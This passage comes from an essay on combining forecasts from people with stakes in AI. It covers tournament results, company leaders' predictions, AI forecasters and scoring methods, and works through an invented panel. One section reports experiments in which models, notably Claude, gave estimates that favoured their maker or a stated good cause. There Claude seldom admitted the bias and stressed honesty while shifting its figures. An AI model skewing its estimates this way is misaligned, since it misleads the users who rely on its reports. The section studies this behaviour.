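| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. If we treat each outcome as a yes-or-no event, the average Brier score is 0.82 for the superforecasters, 0.58 for the experts and 0.69 for the mean of their forecasts. Leaving out the experts because they had more at stake in AI would have made the combined forecast worse.

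The experts expected faster AI progress than the superforecasters did and were more accurate, but they may not have known more. They were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there their forecasts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect too much of it, and the experts did better on AI only because it happened to advance quickly. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

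An analyst could still start with equal weights and use Bayes' rule to update them on the AI results. If the four outcomes were independent, they were about 65 times as probable under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters', so the experts would get 98% of the weight. If the outcomes were so closely linked that they amounted to a single question, the ratio would be about 2.8 and the experts would get 74%.

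These weights would favour the group that was more worried about AI. In the same tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. Equal weights give a combined estimate of 1.7%, a 74% weight for the experts gives 2.3%, and a 98% weight gives 3%. But using these weights assumes that people who predicted test scores well are also better at judging the risk of extinction.

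The tournament provides little support for that assumption. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their forecasts of long-run risks. When an analyst replaces equal weights with accuracy weights, the mean changes by

r × c × d

Here r is the correlation between weights and forecasts, c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and d is the standard deviation of the forecasts. If half the panel gets double weight and the other half gets none, c is 1. With a correlation of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 20 points in the forecasts, even these extreme weights move the mean by only 1 point. They also halve the number of forecasters counted, which makes the mean noisier.

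Given the lack of correlation, an analyst can't use accuracy on questions such as the price of hydrogen or the score on a mathematics test to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust. Weighting forecasters by accuracy, preferably on earlier AI questions, therefore makes sense for AI milestones in the next few years, but there is not yet a good case for doing so for extinction by 2100. The lack of correlation also doesn't show that forecasts of long-run risk are unbiased.

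More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%, so the result will affect the two groups' records differently.

### A prize problem solved early

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

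In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

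LEAP's question has stricter terms than its short title suggests. The answer is "yes" only if the Clay Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify that AI helped substantially. The help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

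Some panellists gave low forecasts because the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. They seem to have misread the question, which requires only a report of a solution. An accuracy score would count their error as poor judgement about AI, even though part of it came from this misreading.

If the answer is "yes", the median forecast for 2030 will have a Brier score of 0.64. The quarter of experts who gave at least 50% will score 0.25 or better, and the quarter who gave 10% or less will score 0.81 or worse. These scores will help to distinguish individuals but not groups, because the four expert groups, superforecasters and the public all gave similar forecasts here too. Reducing the weight of industry staff would therefore have made almost no difference.

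Stakes affected how panellists treated the evidence. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and that the result would come within a year to a year and a half. Optimistic panellists often cited his statement. One pessimist set aside "bullish predictions from corporate spokespeople with vested interests". Another cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

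OpenAI, rather than Hassabis's team, released a solution about two months after his deadline. But his statement was a much better guide than the Clay Institute's, even though the institute had far less to gain from exciting news about AI. The pessimist had a sound reason to suspect Hassabis of exaggerating, but Hassabis also had about 20 people working on the problem and knew how the work was going.

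### What company leaders predicted

Other predictions by prominent people in AI have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted four as misses. The table adds two predictions by company leaders that are not among the Ledger's settled cases.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
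|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years | Missed |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | A Millennium problem solved within 12 to 18 months | About two months late, and by another company |
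| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring systems that find new insights | Hit |

Some of these verdicts depend on how one reads the prediction. The Ledger judged Hinton's prediction by whether radiologists lost their jobs, and their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton had predicted what AI would be able to do. In October 2025, Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic. If so, he was roughly right about his own company and wrong about programmers in general, but only Anthropic could check the figure. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce, which is too hedged to score as right or wrong.

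The Ledger's only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which it credits to Yudkowsky, who took the prepaid bet on catastrophe. Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at a little over 16%, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had put it at 8%, so both thought it was unlikely. Their Brier scores are about 0.71 and 0.85. Counting hits and misses records this modest difference as a success for Yudkowsky and a failure for Christiano.

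A tally of settled predictions is also unfair to people who give early dates. Musk's prediction for 2025 failed as soon as the year ended. Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away can't be settled for years unless such AI arrives sooner. Until then, enthusiasts will have most of the misses even if the sceptics' dates are further from the truth. A prediction that comes true six months late also counts the same as one that never comes true. This may be why company leaders look so much worse in the Ledger's record than in Todd's comparison.

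Discounting forecasts from people with stakes in AI would have helped with Musk's prediction and Altman's claim about agents, but it would have made forecasts of the four XPT outcomes and the Millennium problems worse or left them unchanged. An analyst who ignored everyone with a stake in fast progress would probably have been less accurate over these years, because most of the remaining forecasters underestimated progress.

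The leaders' failed predictions were mostly broad claims, such as AI becoming smarter than any human, while Hassabis was nearly right about a specific project he could observe. A company leader's forecast may therefore deserve more weight when it concerns work inside the company than when it concerns the whole economy. Six predictions are too few to establish this, and choosing famous ones introduces selection bias. Analysts can test the idea by recording the probabilities leaders give for both kinds of forecast.

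### AI systems as forecasters

An analyst could also avoid human stakes by asking AI systems for forecasts, since they have no savings, careers or fear of death. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its test of standard questions. The highest-ranked system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

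Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, which gives it a reason to object, but the institute acknowledges the same problem. Some questions come with a prediction market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the test had reliably beaten that price, so a system could do well on these questions largely by copying the market.

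Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems more directly by giving them the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

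The same competition supports weighting forecasters by accuracy. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, so using only the best ten helped a great deal. But some of that gain is luck if Metaculus chose the ten partly on the same questions.

People who assess AI forecasters can have stakes too. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says the models are now close and discloses that he has been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. His new view suits his work with the company, but the competition results also support it.

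AI systems seem to be much less reliable when forecasting AI than other subjects. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI did so in September. Since AI systems made the same mistake as people, it can probably occur without personal stakes such as a sceptic's pride or a mathematician's fear for their job. One possible cause is relying on how slowly things changed in the past, which works well on most other questions. Replacing a human panel with AI systems would remove personal stakes but might keep this bias.

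### Do models favour their makers?

The companies that train AI models have stakes of their own and could pass them on to the models, deliberately or by accident. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this by telling a model that the user was thinking of investing in a particular AI company, then asking for the chance that the "AI bubble" would pop within five years. The company's name should make no difference. They repeated the question with six companies and compared each model's answers for its own maker with its answers for the others.

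Claude models gave a lower chance of a crash when the company was Anthropic, which made the investment look safer. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google. A second test gave similar results without mentioning any investment, which counts against the innocent explanation that the models were judging whether the company was a good investment. In that test, the user quoted a post that criticised language models and tagged an AI company, then asked how likely it was that any company would reach AGI with such models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were more optimistic when the post tagged Anthropic.

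When asked about the bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that the conflict had affected its estimate. As with human advisers, disclosing a conflict did not remove the bias. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small. They also developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

Another of their experiments resembles the studies that assigned people a stake at random. A model had to estimate a quantity such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. An unbiased model's estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58%.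 In its written reasoning, Claude often stressed honesty while revising the estimate step by step until it crossed the threshold.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) is less directly related to forecasting. It measured how much models play down controversies about their own makers compared with those about other companies. The effect was largest for xAI's Grok 4.20, followed by DeepSeek V3.2. It was much smaller for recent Claude and GPT models, and not statistically significant for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

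None of these experiments compares forecasts with outcomes, so they can't show which of a model's answers was closer to the truth. A better test would be to ask models from different companies to forecast events at each company, such as whether it will meet a revenue target or release the top-scoring model by a certain date. Suppose they give these probabilities.

| Model | Anthropic meets its target | OpenAI meets its target | Difference |
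|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
| GPT | 54% | 50% | 4 points |

Claude favours Anthropic over OpenAI by 8 points more than GPT does. This comparison cancels out any real difference between the companies' prospects and any general tendency of one model to give higher numbers. The 8 points could come from Claude's bias towards Anthropic, GPT's bias towards OpenAI, or both. They could also come from a model having better information about its own maker. Comparing the forecasts with results over a few hundred such questions would separate these explanations.

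The test would not detect a bias in favour of the whole AI industry, because every company in the comparison would benefit equally. An analyst could look for that bias by checking whether models overestimate AI progress more than change in other fields. The Millennium forecast suggests that models currently underestimate AI progress. For now, an analyst who uses AI forecasters can limit favouritism by combining models from several makers and removing company names from questions that don't need them.

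## Scoring forecasters against one another

Past accuracy cannot help much with forecasts about 2050, because the results will arrive decades too late to use in paying forecasters or weighting their predictions. Economists and computer scientists have therefore designed ways to score each person's answers against other people's, which are available immediately. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed over 25 of these methods and could not yet recommend using them, because there is little evidence that they work and most are too complicated to explain to respondents.

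Most of the methods also assume that people care only about their reward, but many AI forecasters also care what decision-makers do with their answers. Lehmann notes that caring about the decision gives people another reason to be honest or dishonest, and that this calls for different methods.

### Predicting another group's median

In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that this encourages honest work, because a forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully can best predict its median by estimating the truth.

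The argument can fail even when nobody has a stake. Suppose three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after building a careful model. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues show that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, and everyone expects careful work to produce the same number.

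Researchers tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. Some could win $100 for being closest to the actual results. Others, under reciprocal scoring, could win it for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prize in a random draw. The main measure of error was in units of the control group's standard deviation, and lower scores were better. The median was −0.53 for people scored on results, −0.52 for people scored against superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of each forecast, people scored on results did slightly better than those scored against superforecasters.

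As Lehmann points out, these participants were predicting experts whom they probably trusted more than themselves, and two groups of equal skill might behave differently. Few of the participants probably had much personal stake in the questions either. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their medians were fairly similar, but nobody can observe the deaths under policies that governments did not adopt, so both teams could have made the same mistake.

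Reciprocal scoring has one clear advantage for people with stakes because the payment comes soon and does not depend on the event. A shareholder has no reason to hedge through her forecast, as she might under a Brier score, and the organiser can ask about extinction.

However, this scoring method rewards forecasters for sharing a bias. Suppose each forecaster earns $100 minus one cent for every squared percentage point between their answer and the other group's median, so that a forecaster who misses by 10 points loses $1. The right figure is 30%, but nearly everyone in both groups answers 40% out of hope. Someone who notices the bias and reports 30% loses $1, while those who report 40% lose nothing. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters who expect others to be biased may not report their own beliefs. Their remedy is to use people with strong forecasting records, who should be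 well calibrated.

Paying domain experts to match superforecasters is a doubtful remedy in AI forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, so matching them would have made the experts' forecasts worse.

Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model and believes 60% should report 30% if she expects the other group's median to be 30%, because reporting 60% would cost her $9. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. But if the fact is a company secret, all 50 outsiders will probably miss it.

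Finally, the reward may be too small to offset a forecaster's stake. If a campaigner gains 20 cents for each point by which her published forecast rises, her best answer is 10 points above the median she expects, which gains her $2 and lowers her survey payment by $1. Multiplying the payments by ten would cut the exaggeration to one point, but no survey could afford to do this for an executive whose statements move a share price.

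The same kind of score can also set forecasters' weights. Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) scored forecasters on results for resolved questions and on closeness to the crowd's forecast for unresolved ones. In data from past tournaments, this identified skilled forecasters better than results alone, mainly when few questions had resolved. On a biased panel, though, it would reduce the weight of forecasters who did not share the bias.

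### Asking one faction to predict another

An analyst who suspects a group of bias can ask everyone else to predict that group's answers. The answers arrive within weeks, so the analyst can use an ordinary scoring rule to pay the predictors for accuracy.

Suppose academics give a milestone a 30% chance and predict that company employees will give it 55% on average. If the academics thought the employees were unbiased and knew everything the academics knew and more, they should have raised their own forecast to 55%. Because they stayed at 30%, they must think the employees are biased or have missed something.

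If the employees actually average 60%, the academics predicted 25 points of the 30-point gap. They did not predict the other five, which could reflect inside knowledge they had not allowed for. An analyst who fully accepted the academics' view would attribute all 25 points to bias and set the bias share k at 25/30, or about 0.83.

The academics may be wrong, and they have stakes of their own. Employees might predict the academics' answers equally well and attribute the gap to academic caution. It is therefore worth asking a third group, with little stake in AI, to predict both groups' answers. Even then, the result measures what people believe about a group's bias. That helps in choosing a range for k but cannot replace comparing forecasts with outcomes.

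### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the economist Dražen Prelec proposed a method that does not require a second group. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating truth telling*, explain, an answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more people give it than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

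ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric one. People also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.

Suppose 40% of a panel says AGI will arrive by 2035, when the panel had predicted 30% on average. "Yes" then scores about 0.29 and "no" about −0.15. Honest answers should score higher because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who expects AGI by 2035 will usually expect more "yes" answers than a sceptic does, and so should think the rest of the panel has underestimated how many there will be.

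Now suppose that 20 of 100 panellists own AI shares and all say "yes" out of hope, while 30% of the other 80 say "yes" on the evidence, so 44% of the panel says "yes". If everybody knows about the shareholders and predicts that 44% will say "yes", both answers score zero and the biased answer gets no bonus. If nobody has thought about the shareholders and the panel predicts 30%, "yes" scores 0.38 and "no" scores −0.22, so the method rewards the bias because the panel didn't anticipate it.

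Experiments with small stakes are more encouraging. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying people for each name they claimed to recognise led them to claim more invented names, but the effect almost vanished when the researchers also told them that truthful answers would score best. In another experiment, which Lehmann attributes to Barrage and Lee (2010), 81% of students said they would vote to donate to a public good when the vote was hypothetical, compared with 40% when the money was real. Telling students about the truth serum lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

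In most such studies, the researchers told people that honesty would pay without explaining the scoring, a practice Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". The promise is true only if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold. A panel of AI researchers that answers every month could work this out, and some members know each other well enough to coordinate. When Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a simple game with a related scoring method many times, the players soon settled on untruthful answers that paid more. People who received a flat fee were more honest.

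Some theoretical models include outside incentives to lie. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) studied bets on how many other people will give the same answer. Lehmann reports that in their model these bets can keep people honest despite an outside incentive, and that larger rewards make them more honest. But the outside incentive also makes people put less effort into finding out the truth.

### The surprisingly popular answer

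A similar idea can combine answers without paying anyone. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that is "more popular than people predict", even if most people chose another.

Suppose we ask 100 people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty-five say "yes" and expect 80% of the group to agree. The other 35 say "no" because they know the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to say "yes". The average prediction is 76.5% for "yes" and 23.5% for "no". Since 35% said "no", more than predicted, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

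The rule works here because the people who know the truth can also foresee the majority's error. In the AGI example, it fails if the panel has overlooked its shareholders. "Yes" gets 44% against a prediction of 30%, so the rule picks "yes", although most people said "no" and the surprise came from the shareholders' hopes. If panellists instead overestimate the number of shareholders, at 40 of the 100, they will predict 58% for "yes", and "no" becomes surprisingly popular. An analyst should therefore tell panellists how many people of each kind are on the panel before asking for predictions.

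Prelec and his co-authors found that their rule gave the right answer more often than majority voting or weighting answers by confidence. Lehmann notes that these are weak benchmarks and that in some later studies the rule did little or no better than simpler methods.

### Shared information and shared motives

Pivoting applies similar reasoning to numerical forecasts, where a plain average gives too little weight to private evidence. People with private evidence know that others have not seen it, so they expect others' forecasts to be closer to what the public reports imply. If the average forecast is f and the average prediction of other people's forecasts is g, moving f away from g should bring it closer to the truth.

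*Neutral Pivoting* compares two versions. The minimal pivot is 2f − g, and the neutral pivot, 3f − 2g, moves twice as far from the plain mean. In large crowds that fit the model, the neutral pivot is the largest correction of this kind that never does worse on average than the plain mean. It beat the plain mean on all twelve of the paper's datasets, including grocery prices, biased coins and trivia. The improvement was small for basketball results, the only real forecasts among them.

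Shared motives are different because people often don't know they have them. Suppose the right figure is 30% and bias has raised a panel's average forecast to 40%. The effect of pivoting then depends on what panellists expect each other to forecast.

| Average prediction of others' forecasts | Likely reason | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Hopeful people think they have seen something others missed | 45% | 50% |
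| 40% | Everyone expects the others to agree | 40% | 40% |
| 45% | Hopeful people overestimate how many share their hopes | 35% | 30% |

Pivoting increases the bias in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and reduces it in the bottom row. The analyst sees f and g but not why they differ.

*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) gives an example that shows the same weakness. One forecaster says 70% and expects the other to say 30%. The other says 30% and expects the first to say 30% too. If one of them knows everything the other knows and more, it must be the one who said 70%, since that forecaster correctly foresaw the disagreement. But a hopeful shareholder who knows that a colleague is sceptical would also say 70% and expect the colleague to say 30%.

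### AI experts who misjudged their colleagues

A survey on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, shows how hard such answers are to interpret. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts how likely digital minds were to exist by 2040 and what the median answer in their own field would be. The experts' pay depended partly on how accurately they predicted their colleagues' answers.

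| Group | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy (18 people) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy, science and social science (20) | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30% | 15% |

The AI researchers and policy experts underestimated their colleagues by 18 points, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest several explanations. Participants may have thought they had special insight, or that their colleagues were too conservative. Professional pressure may stop people from saying in public that digital minds could come soon, so that everyone underestimates how common the view is. Or people who expect digital minds soon may have been more willing to take the survey, and participants did not allow for this.

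These explanations call for different corrections. If the experts had private evidence, the forecast should rise above 50%. The minimal pivot, using the median in place of the mean, would give 68%, and the neutral pivot 86%. If social pressure hid the experts' real views, the survey result is informative about the profession but is no reason to move the forecast. If the survey attracted enthusiasts, the forecast should probably fall, whereas pivoting would raise it.

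For the professional forecasters, the minimal pivot gives about 0%, which would widen the gap between them and the AI group from 35 points to 68. Seven people are far too few for the method, but the example shows that pivoting can move two groups further apart when each has misjudged its own members.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

In LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, panellists also predict how the panel will vote in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported their answers as plain probabilities.

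The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why this was wrong. In an example adapted from that post, a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will if it doesn't. LEAP's scoring is based on squared errors, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 36%, rather than her 23% probability of rapid progress. If the scoring were based on absolute errors, her best answer would be 20%, the share she expects in the more likely future.

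Many panellists may have given that probability anyway. One superforecaster later admitted misreading the question in this way, so it is unclear what the average of 23% measures. The institute corrected its wording, and in the eighth wave it described its AGI question from the start as a forecast of the panel's view. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

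Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP and helped to develop reciprocal scoring, defended this type of question. He argued that a stubborn panelist might call progress "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully predict what the rest of the panel will decide, and that researchers can reward that prediction for accuracy. He also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this one question. titotal accepted that, but replied that researchers cannot separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel using a single number. Someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will answer at random.

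The panel's own stakes add to the difficulty. If many members own AI shares in 2030 and are inclined to call progress rapid, a forecaster who foresees this has an incentive to give a higher answer, even if she expects slow progress.

titotal recommends asking for the probability of rapid progress directly, and then asking separately how the panel will vote. Having both answers could also help to detect strategic reporting. By 2030 the panel will have seen what happened, so shareholders who sincerely expect rapid progress, whether from hope or inside knowledge, should give higher answers than other people to both questions. If they give a higher probability but predict the same vote as everyone else, they may be exaggerating on the question that nobody will score.

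## One panel worked through every method

In this invented example, an analyst asks a panel of nine people how likely it is that some company with annual revenue above $1 billion will employ no human software engineers by the end of 2030. A training agency wants the answer because it will stop funding basic programming courses if the chance is 40% or more.

| Group | Forecasts | Group mean |
|---|---|---|
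| AI company employees who own shares | 80%, 75%, 70%, 60% | 71.25% |
| Academics | 40%, 30%, 25% | 31.67% |
| Forecasters with no known stake | 45%, 35% | 40% |

The record sheet lists "earlier" for the employees, so any bias should raise their forecasts. The analyst first assumes that the academics have no clear stake. The forecasts of the five people outside the companies average 35%, which is 36.25 percentage points below the employees' average.

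| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 460 ÷ 9 | 51.1% |
| Median | The fifth of the nine forecasts in order | 45% |
| Equal weight for each group | (71.25 + 31.67 + 40) ÷ 3 | 47.6% |
| Only people with no known stake | (45 + 35) ÷ 2 | 40% |
| Employees moved halfway to the others' mean (k = 0.5) | (4 × 53.125 + 175) ÷ 9 | 43.1% |
| Employees moved all the way (k = 1) | (4 × 35 + 175) ÷ 9 | 35% |
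| Double weight for employees after better scores on seed questions | (2 × 285 + 175) ÷ 13 | 57.3% |

With a bias share (k) of 0.5, each employee's forecast falls by half the gap, or 18.1 points, and the employees' mean drops to 53.125%. For any k, the panel's corrected mean is 51.1 − 16.1k percent. Setting k to 1 gives the same result as leaving the employees out.

### The formula matters less than k

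The analyst could have averaged the forecasts in other ways. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, includes the log-odds mean among its standard rules. This rule averages the forecasts' log odds and converts the result back to a probability, which here is 51.6%. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts and averaging the other seven gives 50.7%.

The median is further away, at 45%, but it depends on a single forecaster's answer. If she had said 55%, the median would also have been 55%. The harmonic mean, another rule in the same paper, is a poor choice here because it gives 43.7% for "yes" and 39.8% for "no", which don't add up to 100%.

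Raising k from 0 to 1 lowers the mean by 16.1 points and the median by 10. The scale used to subtract the bias hardly matters for this panel. With k = 0.5, subtracting in log odds gives 43.3% instead of 43.1%, though the difference would be larger for forecasts near 0% or 100%.

Tests on real forecasts also suggest that the choice of formula matters little. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared up to 21 methods on three sets of forecasts with known outcomes. Within each set, the methods' average Brier scores differed by no more than about 0.04, too little to rank them with confidence.

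The plain mean and the median were often among the weaker methods, and one of the best pushed the mean away from 50%. Doubling the log odds is a simple way to do this. It would raise this panel's mean only from 51.1% to 52.2% but lower the fully corrected 35% to about 22%, so the choice of k would matter even more.

Evidence from other fields can help narrow the range for k. The experiments on wishes suggested a bias of 4 to 10 points or a little more. The forensic experiment suggested gaps of up to 17 points on a panel whose forecasts have a standard deviation of 20, which is roughly the spread of these nine forecasts. The table shows what each would mean here.

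| Employees' forecasts too high by | k | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.11 | 49.3% |
| 10 points | 0.28 | 46.7% |
| 17 points | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| 36.25 points | 1 | 35% |

An analyst who sets k to 1 therefore assumes a bias more than twice as large as the biggest of these estimates. A bias that large is possible, because AI forecasts are vaguer and harder to check than psychologists' scores, but the analyst should give a reason for assuming it.

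### Accuracy weights pull the other way

Doubling the employees' weight because of their accuracy raises the mean by 6.2 points, while discounting their forecasts because they own shares, with k = 0.5, lowers it by 8.1 points. Two careful analysts could publish means of 57% and 43% from the same nine answers.

The two adjustments are compatible, because a group can be both biased and well informed. Suppose the employees' forecasts on the seed questions were 10 points too high on average, but the employees were much better than the others at telling which events would happen. The analyst could then subtract 10 points from their forecasts and also double their weight:

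(8 × 61.25 + 175) ÷ 13 = 51.2%

This is almost exactly the plain mean. An analyst who made only one of the adjustments would have ended up further from this figure than one who made neither.

But doubling a group's weight requires a lot of evidence. Hanea and colleagues note that measuring accuracy reliably takes many more seed questions when experts give probabilities than when they estimate quantities.

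A real survey also gives little support for weighting optimists and sceptics so differently. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later were slightly more accurate on the 2025 questions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey grouped people by their timelines, not their stakes, so employees with shares could still have a better or worse record than others.

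### If the academics lean low

The academics may have a stake too. Suppose all three have argued for years that AI is overrated, and this makes their forecasts too low. Then the others' mean of 35% is too low a target for correcting the employees' forecasts, because three of those five people are academics.

The analyst can instead move both groups halfway towards the two forecasters' mean of 40%. The employees' mean falls to 55.6% and the academics' rises to 35.8%. The k = 0.5 line becomes

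(4 × 55.625 + 3 × 35.833 + 2 × 40) ÷ 9 = 45.6%

compared with 43.1% before. If only the academics are biased and the employees simply know more, the analyst should leave the employees' forecasts alone and move the academics halfway towards the other six people's mean of 60.8%. The aggregate then rises to 56.0%. So even with k fixed at 0.5, the answer can be anywhere from 43% to 56%, depending on which groups the analyst considers biased.

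When the analyst corrects both groups, the result depends heavily on the two forecasters treated as neutral. If each had answered 10 points higher, the plain mean would have risen by 2.2 points and the corrected figure by 6.1. Analysts should therefore recruit more than two people for the neutral group and check its members' stakes as carefully as everyone else's.

### Reporting the result

The analyst should fix the groups, the direction of each stake and the values of k before seeing any forecasts. On this panel, combining the academics and forecasters into one group of outsiders, then weighting the two remaining groups equally, raises the result from 47.6% with three groups to 53.1%. The adjustment was meant to limit the employees' influence, but it now gives them half the total weight, up from four-ninths in the plain mean.

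A dispute about the study of 71 research teams and immigration shows that even a measurement of bias can depend on such choices. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reported that five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the results of pro- and anti-immigration teams. But *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) found that Borjas and Breznau had coded one variable in a way that effectively excluded 80 results from four teams that did not fit the pattern. With those results included, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

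Auspurg and Brüderl report in *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* that they ran 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two close variants. Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). While the dispute remains unsettled, Borjas and Breznau's study is weak evidence that ideology changes researchers' results.

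Blind analysis offers some protection against such choices. Stanford News (2015) describes it as altering the data so that scientists don't know their real results until they have mostly finished the analysis. For the panel, a colleague could shuffle the group labels among the nine forecasts. The analyst would then build and check the spreadsheet with the wrong labels, and see the right ones only when the method was final. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who recommend wider use of blind analysis, add that it can help investigators consider the opposite of what they expect.

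The published result should begin with the uncorrected mean and median, followed by the mean for each group, so readers who disagree with the analyst's k can apply their own. The Forecasting Research Institute already separates groups this way for LEAP.

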